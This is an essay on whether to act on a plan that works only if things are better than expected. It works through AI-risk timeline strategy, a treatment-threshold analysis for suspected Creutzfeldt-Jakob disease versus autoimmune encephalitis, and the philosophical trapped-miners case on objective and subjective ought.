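# Does the duty to act weaken when a plan works only in the optimistic scenario?

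## Two scenarios, two plans and the objection to planning for the hopeful one

People who face a possible catastrophe usually have to commit to a plan before they know how bad their situation is. Sometimes the best plan they can find would help only if things are better than they expect. A drug may work only against the milder of two diseases that fit the symptoms, or a sea wall may take ten years to build when the engineers expect the flood in five. Is it right to follow such a plan, and does the duty to act weaken when no better plan is available? These questions of ethics and decision theory have become practical for people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence. Some of them expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within a few years, and some of their plans would take longer than that.

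### A worked example

Suppose a planner doesn't know which of two scenarios is true. In the likelier scenario, which has a probability of 80%, catastrophe comes soon. In the optimistic scenario, which has a probability of 20%, it comes later or is easier to handle. The planner can carry out only one of two plans. Plan P raises everyone's chance of survival by 30 percentage points in the optimistic scenario and does nothing in the likelier one. Plan Q raises it by 2 percentage points in both.

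| | Likelier scenario (80%) | Optimistic scenario (20%) | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 0 points | 30 points | 6 points |
| Plan Q | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |

A plan's marginal effect is the difference it makes within one scenario. Its expected effect is the sum of its marginal effects, each multiplied by the probability of its scenario. For P that is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, and for Q it is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2 points. P does three times as much good as Q in expectation, even though it will probably do none.

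Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources on AI risk, relies on the same two factors and calls the marginal effect "leverage". It adds that survival may be worth more in one scenario than in another. It estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027. The example ignores such differences, but one of that size would not change the ranking of P and Q, whichever scenario it favoured.

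The two plans tie when p × 30 = 2, so P keeps its lead as long as the probability of the optimistic scenario is above one in fifteen, or about 6.7%. If the probability stays at 20%, P's effect in that scenario can fall from 30 points to 10 before the plans tie. This margin is comfortable if the planner has misjudged only one of the numbers. But the same hopefulness could easily lead the planner to overestimate both, and if each is twice what it should be, P has a 10% chance of gaining 15 points. Its expected gain is then 1.5 points, less than Q's 2.

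### Three versions of the objection

The "this world" objection is that one should plan to save everyone in the scenario where the catastrophe is coming, but P saves nobody in that scenario. People can mean different things by this objection, and the reply depends on which they mean.

They may mean that a sensible person plans for what is probable. The philosopher Toby Ord argues against this in *Broad timelines* (2026), an essay on how to plan when nobody knows when AI will transform the world. He uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI early. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Ord thinks it would clearly be a mistake to act as if AI will arrive in the next term because that term has the highest probability, since doing so ignores the other 65%. Advice to plan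 for the most probable scenario also depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the 80% scenario in the example is split into five possible years of arrival at 16% each, the optimistic scenario becomes the most probable one, even though the planner has learned nothing new.

Ord's cases are easier than P. In one, a mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. In another, a book needs about five years to have any influence, and Ord sees a 1-in-5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. In both cases the less likely outcome is the bad one, whereas P depends on a less likely good outcome. The calculation is the same, though: P has an 80% chance of being useless, so it keeps 20% of its 30 points, which is still more than Q offers.

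The objection is right that uncertainty does not entitle a planner to believe whichever credible timeline they prefer (in this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI or something like it arrives). Ord makes the same point against government ministers who like to pick a convenient forecast. A planner may choose P because the optimistic scenario has a 20% chance, but the critic is right to object if the planner then forgets about the other 80%.

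Or the critic may mean that effort should go where the harm is. If people without any plan have a 10% chance of survival in the likelier scenario and 50% in the optimistic one, the overall chance of death is 82%, and 72 of those 82 points come from the likelier scenario. P reduces none of those 72 points, so it seems perverse to concentrate on the remaining 10.

The reply is that the size of a harm limits what a plan could achieve in that scenario but doesn't determine what it will achieve. That also depends on the scenario's tractability, meaning how far added effort can change the outcome. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) sorts possible futures by how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, and the company uses this to decide where to aim its research. Anthropic, which builds AI systems itself, expected safety research to do little in the most pessimistic scenarios, where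 safety is essentially unsolvable, and aimed its programme at intermediate ones in which a large effort could succeed. In the pessimistic case, it still planned to collect evidence that safety techniques fail and to sound the alarm. The right lesson from this version of the objection seems to be that it is worth searching hard for anything that works at all where most of the harm lies. In the example, that search has already produced Q.

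A comment exchange on *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, an essay by an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, has the same structure. A reader asks whether the worlds with the shortest timelines should "be given up". The reply is that if nothing productive could be expected to work within three years, people should stop wasting time on those worlds and do things that take longer. It leaves open whether that condition holds.

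Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on Ord's essay that most people should focus on an early arrival of powerful AI. He thinks that most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier scenarios, that a near future is easier to aim at because less will have changed, and that work done for an early arrival transfers to a late one better than the reverse. If he is right, the plan that corresponds to Q often does far better than 2 points in real choices about AI, and the example makes P look better than it should. This seriously challenges the example's numbers but not its method, since Greenblatt also reasons from probability and leverage.

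The version that gives the objection its name holds that the planner owes something to the people in the actual world, and that planning for the optimistic scenario deserts them in favour of people who probably do not exist. But the same people live or die in both scenarios, and none of them knows which one they are in. On the baselines above, each of them has an 18% chance of survival if the planner does nothing, 20% under Q and 24% under P. Someone who cares about the actual people has reason to look at those figures. Q would still have been the better choice if the likelier scenario turns out to be actual, which the planner expects with 80% probability. Philosophers describe this difference by distinguishing the objective ought, which is what would be best given all the facts, from the subjective ought, which is what it is right to do on the evidence one has.

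A post on the forum LessWrong, *continue working on hard alignment don't give up*, comes close to this version. Its author thinks alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want it to, is hard. The author observes that some people have started to act as if it were easy, reasoning that everyone is doomed otherwise. They call this playing their outs, after the unlikely cards that could still save a losing player. The author calls it "taking refuge in falsehood" and asks people to work under true assumptions.

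Yet the post begins by comparing the probability that alignment is hard, multiplied by the value one can get in that case, with the same product for the easy case. Its author stays with the hard case because it seems probable enough and a plan for it seems workable enough. The author is therefore calculating expected effect, and believes they have a much better Q. The charge of falsehood is fair against people who have talked themselves into believing that alignment is easy, but not against someone who puts the chance of that at 20% and chooses P on that basis.

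### What the planner is hoping for

Not every optimistic scenario can support P. A plan can add 30 points to the chance of survival only if that chance is 70% or lower to begin with, so the scenario has to be a dangerous one. If the hope is that there is no danger at all, everyone survives whatever the planner does, and P sits idle. Scott Alexander accepts this about a plan he favours in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If AI is on course to bring only a few modest innovations in the 2040s, he writes, then he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters". Anthropic likewise describes the stakes of its own work as much lower if catastrophic failures are unlikely regardless. (Anthropic reserves the word "optimistic" for that case. For a planner who expects the worst, its intermediate scenarios are the ones that play the part of the optimistic scenario here.)

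Whether "I expect disaster, but there is a 20% chance that I am wrong" is a reason for P depends on what the planner would be wrong about. Suppose half of the 20% is a scenario with no danger. P then has only a 10% chance of mattering, so its expected effect drops to 3 points. Q also does nothing where there is no danger, so its expected effect drops to 1.8 points, and P is still ahead. If three quarters of the 20% is free of danger, P gets 1.5 points and Q gets 1.7, so Q is now better. People who give a single figure for the chance that things go better than they fear leave out how much of that chance is free of danger, which decides between the two plans.

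P is useful if the danger is real but comes later. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) on reprogenetics, the genomic engineering of future children, defends such a plan. He hopes that a generation of much more intelligent people could find a way to survive AGI, which he defines more strictly than usual as a system likely to take over the world shortly after its creation. He acknowledges that the plan is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. He thinks a later AGI would be just as deadly, so the plan would still be needed, and the delay would give it time to work. His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), recommends work that would save humanity if AGI arrives in 20 or 50 years, in addition to work for an arrival within 10. A community can pursue both P and Q in this way, even where a single planner cannot.

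The danger may also come on schedule but prove easier to handle, or other people may help more than the planner expects. Alexander's favoured plan comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a detailed scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Such cooperation would create conditions in which further work could make AI safe, though it would not do so by itself. Extra work could therefore make a large difference.

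When the danger is easier to avert, it is harder to judge how much extra effort would help. If alignment is so easy that ordinary commercial work will solve it, extra effort adds nothing, just as in the scenario with no danger. Planners may also be tempted to raise the probability of the easy case whenever current systems behave well. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which a researcher wrote for colleagues at Anthropic and then made public, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. It still gives hard scenarios substantial probability because the main expected difficulties, such as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, have not arrived yet. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, good results today would appear in both scenarios and give planners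 little evidence about which one they are in.

### Which plan, and how much effort

Whether to choose P or Q is a separate question from how strong the duty is to carry out the chosen plan, but people sometimes argue about the first as if it were the second. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, written by an organiser, describes volunteers who grow frustrated with a strategy that needs about three to six years and say that anyone committed to it is not taking the problem seriously enough. The volunteers disagree with the plan but present this as a doubt about commitment, even though a person can work as hard as possible on a slow plan. Ord keeps the two questions separate. He argues for more projects that take five years or longer, then stresses that none of this implies "we can slack off", since nobody knows whether the race is a sprint or a marathon.

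In the example, comparing P's 6 points with Q's 2 shows where the planner should direct effort, but not how much effort the planner owes. Suppose for now that the strength of a duty follows the expected benefit of acting. Then the duty to carry out P is weaker than the duty to carry out a plan that gained 30 points in both scenarios, since P's expected benefit is a fifth as large. But it is stronger than the duty the planner had when Q was the only plan available, because P's expected benefit is three times Q's. Whether the duty has weakened depends on which of these it is compared with, and the planner never had a plan that gained 30 points in both scenarios.

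## A doctor choosing between a treatable and an untreatable diagnosis

Doctors sometimes follow a plan that will help only if the more likely diagnosis is wrong. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), in which misfolded proteins destroy the brain, is always fatal, usually within a year. Early on it can look like autoimmune encephalitis, an immune attack on the brain that drugs can often halt or reverse. The case report *Probable Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease With Negative Cerebrospinal Fluid (CSF) 14-3-3 Protein* describes a patient whose doctors thought CJD was probable but gave five days of intravenous immunoglobulin, a treatment for encephalitis, while they waited for further tests.

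The probability of the treatable disease depends on which patients one counts. Van Steenhoven, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2026), in *Autoimmune Encephalitis as Treatment-Responsive Cause of Rapidly Progressive Dementia*, followed 147 Dutch patients who had developed dementia within a year of their first symptoms. Autoimmune encephalitis was the cause in 39% of them and CJD in 12%. Treatable disease is much less likely once doctors suspect CJD. *Neuronal-surface antibodies are uncommon in patients with a final diagnosis*, a review of antibody studies, describes a series of 346 such patients, of whom only six (1.7%) had a treatable antibody disorder. All six improved or stabilised with treatment. The example below keeps the earlier figure of 20% for the optimistic scenario, in which the patient has encephalitis.

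### When the less likely disease is worth treating

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a rule for such decisions in 1975. It gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which starts by giving each possible outcome a value. Applied to this patient, the four outcomes are:

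| | Encephalitis (probability p) | CJD (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

The expected value of treating is p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2, and the expected value of not treating is p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4. Subtracting the value of not treating from the value of treating gives p × (U1 − U3) − (1 − p) × (U4 − U2). U1 − U3 is B, the benefit of treating someone who has the treatable disease, and U4 − U2 is H, the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treating is therefore better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H/(B + H).

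Suppose treatment raises the chance of survival by 40 percentage points if the patient has encephalitis and does harm equivalent to 2 points if the patient has CJD. Treatment then has a positive expected benefit if the probability of encephalitis is above 2/42, or about 4.8%. If that probability is 20%, the doctor should treat, even though the treatment will probably leave the patient slightly worse off.

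The harm has to be an "equivalent" because nobody survives CJD, so treatment can't lower the chance of survival. If survival were all that mattered, H would be zero and any chance of encephalitis would justify treatment. The 2 points stand for the side effects and the days in hospital. They mean that a patient would give up a 2-point chance of surviving some other illness to avoid them. A harsher treatment raises the threshold:

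| Harm in CJD (H) | Threshold | Expected effect of treating at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.8% | +6.4 points |
| 5 points | 11.1% | +4 points |
| 10 points | 20% | 0 |
| 15 points | 27.3% | −4 points |

The answer flips at 10 points, although neither the diseases nor their probabilities have changed.

The severity of CJD doesn't affect this calculation, because only the difference between U2 and U4 matters. This is why doctors treat for the treatable disease even when it is the less likely diagnosis.

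But the likelier scenario still affects the sum, because its probability multiplies H. Plan P in the earlier example did nothing in that scenario, so it only had to beat plan Q. A drug with side effects does harm in the likelier scenario, so that scenario's 80% probability counts against the drug. The "this world" objection is stronger against a plan that makes people worse off in the scenario they are probably in than against one that merely fails to help them there.

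If the chance of a treatable disease is 1.7% and B is 40 points, treatment makes sense only if H is below about 0.7 points. Giving immunotherapy to everyone with suspected CJD would therefore require a nearly harmless drug. But doctors can usually estimate a patient's chances more accurately than by using the average. None of the six treatable patients in that series met the criteria for even possible CJD, so a careful examination should have made encephalitis look more likely for them.

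### What goes into the two numbers

Immunotherapy can cause serious harm. *Autoimmune Encephalitis Misdiagnosis in Adults* (Flanagan, Geschwind and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the records of 107 patients at six specialist centres who had been wrongly diagnosed with autoimmune encephalitis. Of the 84 who had immunotherapy, 17 (20%) had adverse reactions on record, including psychosis and heart failure. The true number may be higher, since the researchers relied on notes made at the time.

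Only two of the 107 had CJD. About half had psychiatric or functional neurological disorders (real symptoms without structural damage to the nervous system), and the median time from first symptoms to the correct diagnosis was 16 months. For these patients, H also includes the delay in the right treatment. A doctor who considers only two diagnoses will overlook that delay.

Steroids may also speed up the untreatable disease. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease mimicking Hashimoto's encephalopathy* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 67-year-old woman who received high-dose steroids because her blood tests suggested a treatable autoimmune condition. She improved for three days but got rapidly worse within a week. Tests then confirmed CJD, and she died eight months after her first symptoms. Wu and colleagues cite a similar Korean case and say steroids might accelerate CJD, but that causality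 cannot be established. Patients with CJD deteriorate quickly anyway, so two cases are weak evidence.

B is uncertain too, because a treatment may fail even when the diagnosis is right. *Threshold analysis* (2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's rule to allow for this. If the drug in the example works in only half of the patients with encephalitis and does the other half the same 2 points of harm, B falls from 40 to 19 and the threshold doubles to 9.5%. *Clinical predictors of encephalitis in UK adults* notes that early treatment seems to help in proven autoimmune encephalitis, but that no randomised trial has tested when to start treatment in suspected cases.

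Patients differ in how much they mind side effects, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for this. Suppose a patient minds them five times as much as the example assumed, and would suffer them with either disease. H rises to 10 and B falls to 32, so the threshold is 10/42, or about 24%. With a 20% chance of having the treatable disease, this patient can reasonably refuse a treatment that another patient with the same chance should accept.

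### Waiting for a test

The 1975 rule assumes that the doctor has no more tests to run. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer dropped that assumption and derived two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. Testing is worthwhile only between them, where the result could improve the decision enough to justify the test's risks.

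For a patient who is deteriorating, the main drawback of a test may be the wait. Wu and colleagues had to send spinal fluid away for a highly accurate prion test, and results took about a week. Suppose a perfect test takes that long. Waiting for it spares patients with CJD the drug, an expected gain of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points in the example. But patients with encephalitis lose some of their 40 points while they wait. If they lose more than 8, the expected loss exceeds 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points and the doctor should treat at once. So even a perfect test can fail to tell the two diseases apart in time.

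Doctors can also test and treat together. Wu and colleagues recommend sending off the prion tests before starting steroids or at the same time. If the result is CJD, the doctor can stop, and the patient has been harmed by only a week's treatment instead of a full course. *Autoimmune Encephalitis in Acute Care*, a review of hospital treatment, similarly advises starting immunotherapy before the antibody results arrive if suspicion is high and doctors have reasonably excluded other causes, especially infection. A plan aimed at the optimistic scenario is much easier to defend if the planner will soon learn whether that scenario is true and can change the plan if it isn't.

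### Do doctors follow the rule?

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave written cases to 41 people, all but two of them practising physicians. Some cases described a patient with a 50% chance of a blood clot in the lung and no further test available. In the basic version, 98% would treat, and when the benefits were larger relative to the harms, everyone would. When the benefits were relatively smaller, only 39% would treat, although treating still had the higher expected value. The participants had read an explanation of the expected-value rule, and most said they already knew the principles behind it.

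The physicians moved in the direction the rule predicts, but many wanted better odds than it requires before risking a harmful treatment. A model based on anticipated regret matched 76% of the decisions in that last version. This was a small survey about imaginary patients, and it can't show whether the reluctance was a mistake. The rule gives a point lost through treatment the same weight as a point lost through lack of treatment. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it will set a higher threshold.

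The better-documented problem in hospitals near the end of life is too much treatment. *Non-beneficial treatments in hospital at the end of life* (2016), a systematic review of 38 studies, found that on average 33 to 38% of patients near death received treatment that could not benefit them. *Contemporary Patterns of End-of-Life Care Among Medicare Beneficiaries With Advanced Cancer* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the insurance claims of 33,744 Americans who had died with advanced cancer and found signs of potentially aggressive care in 45%.

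Studies of people who died can't show whether doctors are wrong to treat for the less likely diagnosis. If doctors treat 100 patients like the one in the example, about 80 will turn out to have CJD. A study of the dead would count all 80 as treated without benefit and leave out the survivors, even though treating was right on the evidence available. The ASCO Post's *Chemotherapy Administration and Survival in Patients With Very Advanced Solid Tumors* reports that critics have made the same complaint about a standard American measure of chemotherapy in the last 14 days of life.

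Canavan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole practices, using records of more than 78,000 adults with advanced cancers at 144 practices, according to The ASCO Post's *End-of-Life Systemic Therapy May Not Improve Survival*. Patients with very advanced tumours lived no longer at practices that were more likely to give chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life. The comparison was not randomised and could have missed a benefit to a few patients, but it suggests that B was close to zero for most patients.

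If the treatment has no benefit (B = 0), the threshold is H/H, or 100%, and no amount of hope justifies treating. A remaining chance is a reason to treat only if it is a chance that the treatment will help.

White, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments*, tested whether reminding doctors that a patient is probably dying reduces such treatment. Three Australian hospitals introduced the reminders to 14 clinical teams at randomly assigned times, and the trial covered 4,268 admissions of older patients at risk of dying. Admissions to intensive care did not fall. The pandemic disrupted the hospitals during the trial, but the result still suggests that telling doctors which scenario is likelier isn't enough to change treatment.

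### What the doctor owes a patient who cannot be cured

The doctor uses the threshold to decide whether to give the drug. But the doctor also has duties that don't depend on a cure, such as relieving suffering, and the prospect of CJD matters a great deal for these. The woman in Wu and colleagues' report had what looked like continuous seizures, and two drugs brought temporary improvement, although the disease continued. Palliative care can also prevent useless treatment. *The ALLAN trial* cites a randomised study of people with metastatic lung cancer in which early palliative care halved the risk of receiving intravenous chemotherapy in the last two months of life.

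Doctors also have a duty to tell the truth. Van Steenhoven and colleagues consider an early, certain diagnosis of CJD crucial for patients and carers because it lets doctors counsel them early in the disease. White and colleagues warn that when doctors avoid these conversations, patients can be poorly prepared for death and may suffer unnecessarily.

A doctor who prescribes steroids can easily give the family false hope, because people tend to assume that doctors treat the disease they believe the patient has. Three good days would seem to confirm that assumption, though Wu and colleagues stress that a brief improvement does not rule out CJD. The family might then put off a visit or a farewell until the patient can no longer take part. That loss is part of the harm of treating if the doctor says nothing, but the doctor can prevent most of it by explaining beforehand that CJD is more likely,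 that the drug is for a different disease, and that a few good days will prove little.

Such honesty need not feel like abandonment. The 2016 review's researchers recommend frank talk when medicine has no more to offer. VITAS's *International Study Finds Widespread Use of Non Beneficial Treatments among Terminally Ill* quotes them as adding, "This does not mean clinicians or families are abandoning their patient."

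The doctor should therefore give the steroids, because the duty to attempt a cure now applies to encephalitis, where an attempt can succeed. A critic who tells the doctor to plan for CJD is right about comfort and honesty, but wrong to conclude that the doctor should withhold the steroids. The duties of care are as strong as they would be if the doctor were certain of CJD, and they apply before anyone knows the diagnosis.

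Usually the doctor can do both. The choice is harder when the treatment is so demanding that it would use up the patient's last lucid weeks. H should include that loss, and if the patient values those weeks at more than 10 points, the doctor should not attempt a cure and should let the patient spend them at home.

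## Trapped miners whose location is unknown

The doctor could usually prepare for both diseases, but rescuers who have time for only one plan face a harder choice. Moral philosophers have studied this choice through a case about a flooding mine. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers think the two equally likely. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten miners live if the rescuers block the shaft they are in, but all ten drown if the rescuers block the other one, because all the water then flows to them. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

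| | Miners in A (50%) | Miners in B (50%) | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) presents the case in this form. Kolodny and MacFarlane took it from Derek Parfit's unpublished paper *What We Together Do* (1988), which has floodgates instead of sandbags, and Parfit in turn credits Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). Parfit concludes that the rescuers should settle for saving nine. Kolodny and MacFarlane expect most reasonable moral theories to agree, including those that don't judge acts by their consequences. Yet the rescuers know that they aren't doing what is best, because blocking whichever shaft the miners are in would save one more.

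Frank Jackson published a medical case with the same structure in 1991, and *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith 2011) discusses a version with numbers. A physician, Jill, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would certainly cure him partially (worth 40). One of drugs A and C would cure him completely (worth 50), and the other would kill him (worth −100), but Jill cannot tell from her evidence which is which. Drugs A and C therefore each have an expected value of 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25, so Jill should prescribe B, although she knows that one of the other drugs is better.

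### Objective and subjective ought

Parfit uses the miners to distinguish objective rightness, which depends on all the morally relevant facts, from subjective rightness, which depends on what the agent has reason to believe. He denies that unreasonable beliefs can justify an act, so it isn't right for rescuers to block A just because they have talked themselves into believing that the miners are there.

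If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers objectively ought to block A. The demand to "save everyone in this world" amounts to this, and it correctly describes what people with full knowledge would do. But "this world" means whichever scenario is actual, and the rescuers don't know which one that is, so the demand doesn't help them choose a shaft. Parfit thinks objective rightness is the ideal of a moral theory but has little practical importance, because nobody can aim at the truth rather than at what they have reason to believe.

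The rescuers can save everyone only in the sense that nothing stops them from blocking the right shaft. That doesn't help them decide what to do, because they don't know which shaft is the right one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers two people who would each choose a shaft for a silly reason: one likes the letter A and the other likes B. If the miners are in A, the first would succeed by trying and the second would fail, but it seems odd to say that only the first can save them. Schwarz thinks that both can in one sense, because the right action is open to them, and that neither can in another, because neither knows which action it is.

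Muñoz and Spencer argue in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’* that an objective ought can be a bad guide even when one knows it. On their account, the rescuers know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, because they either objectively ought to block A or objectively ought to block B. They could easily block one, but doing so at random would save five miners in expectation instead of nine. A reply, *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020), denies that the rescuers know they objectively ought to block a shaft, since they might block the wrong one and kill everyone. On both views, the fact that only blocking a shaft could save all ten is a poor reason to block one.

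### A jammed gate at the likelier shaft

The standard case favours a safe option, whereas a planner who chooses a plan like P is gambling on a scenario that probably isn't the actual one. A case with different numbers fits the "this world" objection better. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the miners are in shaft A and a 20% chance that they are in shaft B. Each shaft has an escape gate, and the rescuers have time to work on only one. The gate at A has jammed, and work on it will save at most one miner. Work on the gate at B will save all ten if they are there. If the rescuers do nothing, all ten will drown.

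| | Miners in A (80%) | Miners in B (20%) | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on gate A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Work on gate B | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The rescuers should work on gate B, even though they will probably find nobody behind it. They should switch to gate A if the probability that the miners are behind gate B falls below one in eleven (about 9%), or if they find that work on gate A could save three people instead of one. The demand to save everyone is not a reason to switch, because nobody can save everyone behind gate A. If the miners are there, the most that the rescuers objectively ought to do is save one.

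The critic can point out that work on gate A has an 80% chance of being the objectively right act, while work on gate B has only a 20% chance. But Parfit rejects the rule that one should do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. He considers it too simple, because in his case one should choose the option that saves nine miners, even though it is certain to be objectively wrong.

Suppose a driver approaches a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, in which case it would be best to speed through, but the driver shouldn't do so. Kolodny and MacFarlane, who give this example, credit the philosopher Allan Gibbard with the explanation that ranking the options in each scenario doesn't show how much better one is than another, which a driver who might cause a crash needs to know. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine, even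 with the same probabilities and the same ranking. At the mine, gate B is four times as likely as gate A to be the wrong choice, but wrongly choosing B loses one life that could have been saved, while wrongly choosing A loses ten.

The standard case doesn't quite prove that gate B is right, because someone could choose the certain nine just to avoid risk. The same aversion might lead them to gate A, which offers an 80% chance of saving somebody. It would have to be strong, though, because gate B is better as long as saving ten people is worth more than four times as much as saving one. A miner would find it hard to share this preference. If each miner in A is equally likely to be the one who gets out, each has an 8% chance of survival when the rescuers choose gate A and a 20% chance when they choose gate B.

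### From "they are probably in A" to "work on A"

The argument for gate A has two premises. If the miners are in A, we ought to work on gate A, and they are probably in A. It seems to follow that we probably ought to work on gate A, and so should start. Both premises seem true, so if the conclusion is false, the inference must be faulty.

Kolodny and MacFarlane found the same problem in the standard case. The rescuers accept that if the miners are in A, they ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. They know the miners are in one or the other. It seems to follow that they ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts the obvious answer that they ought to block neither.

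Kolodny and MacFarlane's solution is that an "if" clause changes the information we use to judge the "ought". To assess "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A", we add to what we know the supposition that the miners are in A. Given that information, it would be best to block A. But the miners can be in A without the rescuers knowing it, so it doesn't follow that the rescuers ought to block A on the information they have. Kolodny and MacFarlane therefore deny that modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", is always valid for ordinary conditionals, though they argue that it is safe once we know that P is true.

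The inference is also safe when Q doesn't depend on what anyone knows. In another of their examples, the miners have a jackhammer if they are in A and a blowtorch if they are in B. Rescuers who think A is 80% likely can infer that the miners probably have a jackhammer. They can also infer that working on gate A would probably save more people than working on gate B. But they can't infer that they ought to work on gate A, because that depends on their uncertainty, including the 20% chance that ten people are behind gate B.

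Rescuers can also make the faulty step in reverse. Having decided on gate B, they might reason that they ought not to work on gate A, that they ought to work on it if the miners are there, and that the miners therefore aren't there. Kolodny and MacFarlane use an argument of this form to show how badly the rule can fail, since nobody can find out where the miners are by thinking about what the rescuers ought to do. Rescuers at gate B should still think there is an 80% chance that they are at the wrong gate.

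Giving up modus ponens would be a serious loss, and Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, thinks we don't have to. Even if the miners are in A, he denies that the rescuers ought, all things considered, to block it. If they blocked it and the miners turned out to be inside, he thinks bystanders should blame them for taking an irresponsible risk, even though they got lucky. He accepts that blocking A would be the best thing to happen, but he compares such judgments to "it would be good if there was no cancer", which doesn't prescribe any action. This is a natural way to understand "save everyone in this world", and it explains why the demand sounds undeniable yet gives the rescuers no guidance.

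### Do objectivists choose the other gate?

Objectivists hold that what a person really ought to do depends only on the facts, known or unknown. If they are right, the "this world" objection seems to have serious theoretical support. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham gives a qualified defence of objectivism and counts Judith Jarvis Thomson among its supporters. In one of his cases, Chen can turn on a light to help Gomez look for her wallet. All of Chen's evidence suggests that this is harmless, but someone has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Objectivists say that Chen acts wrongly if she flips the switch, though nobody should blame her for it. She would even deserve blame for refusing to help.

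Graham still allows people to take their uncertainty into account. He argues that they can use an objective theory to assess each possible outcome, and then a reasonable decision theory to choose between their options. Rescuers who do this by following the ordinary rule of expected value will go to gate B. If the miners turn out to be in A, the objectivist will say that the rescuers did wrong but are not to blame.

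Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, finds it unsatisfactory to have more than one "ought". If an adviser tells Jill that she objectively ought to give one drug and subjectively ought to give another, she can fairly reply that she wants to know which drug to give. Zimmerman ties the single "ought" to the agent's evidence. In his first, rough formulation, one ought to choose whatever is probably the best option, so the rescuers ought to choose gate A. In the version that Smith discusses, one ought to choose the option with the greatest expectable value (roughly, its value averaged over the outcomes that are possible given the evidence), so they ought to choose gate B. Graham describes Jackson's position as mixed, because it makes wrongness depend both on what the agent believes about the facts and on how good or bad those believed outcomes really are.

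Zimmerman's main argument is that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong, and a conscientious Jill would give drug B, so giving it can't be wrong. According to a review of his later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, this is a real difficulty for objectivists but not a decisive one. Smith thinks the argument fails. Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person may risk doing wrong, so Smith asks why Jill may give drug B when Jill is 99.998% sure that it's wrong, but not when she is completely sure.

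Smith also uses the argument against Zimmerman's own view. Harry, another physician, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose between two treatments. The worst possible result has a value of −30 without treatment and −110 or −160 with the treatments, since the patient might lose the use of a hand. Harry doesn't know the probabilities, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not maximise expectable value. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry might still leave the tremor untreated to avoid the worst results, while knowing that this is wrong by Zimmerman's standard. She uses the case to show that this way of arguing would eliminate one standard after another, and doesn't conclude that people should always avoid the worst case.

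Harry's case is a fair warning to anyone who relies on expected effects, because planners often have little basis for their probabilities. At the mine, trying to avoid the worst case doesn't help rescuers choose between the gates, since they might save nobody at either. A rescuer without probabilities could instead compare the most lives that could be lost by wrongly choosing each gate. That number is one for gate B and ten for gate A, so gate B is still the better choice.

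These philosophers therefore disagree mainly about how to judge the rescuers afterwards. They can differ over whether rescuers who found nobody behind gate B did wrong, but objectivism gives the rescuers no reason to have gone to gate A.

### Finding the miners or freeing the gate

Objectivists have a stronger argument when they appeal to advice. Suppose a rescuer says that she ought to leave both shafts open, and someone who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." Kolodny and MacFarlane think the adviser is really disagreeing with her, even though her answer was right on her evidence. They quote Thomson's remark that when people ask her for moral advice, she has to find out what is the case and not merely what they believe. A critic can correct a planner in this way if he knows that the catastrophe is coming soon, but not if he shares the planner's uncertainty.

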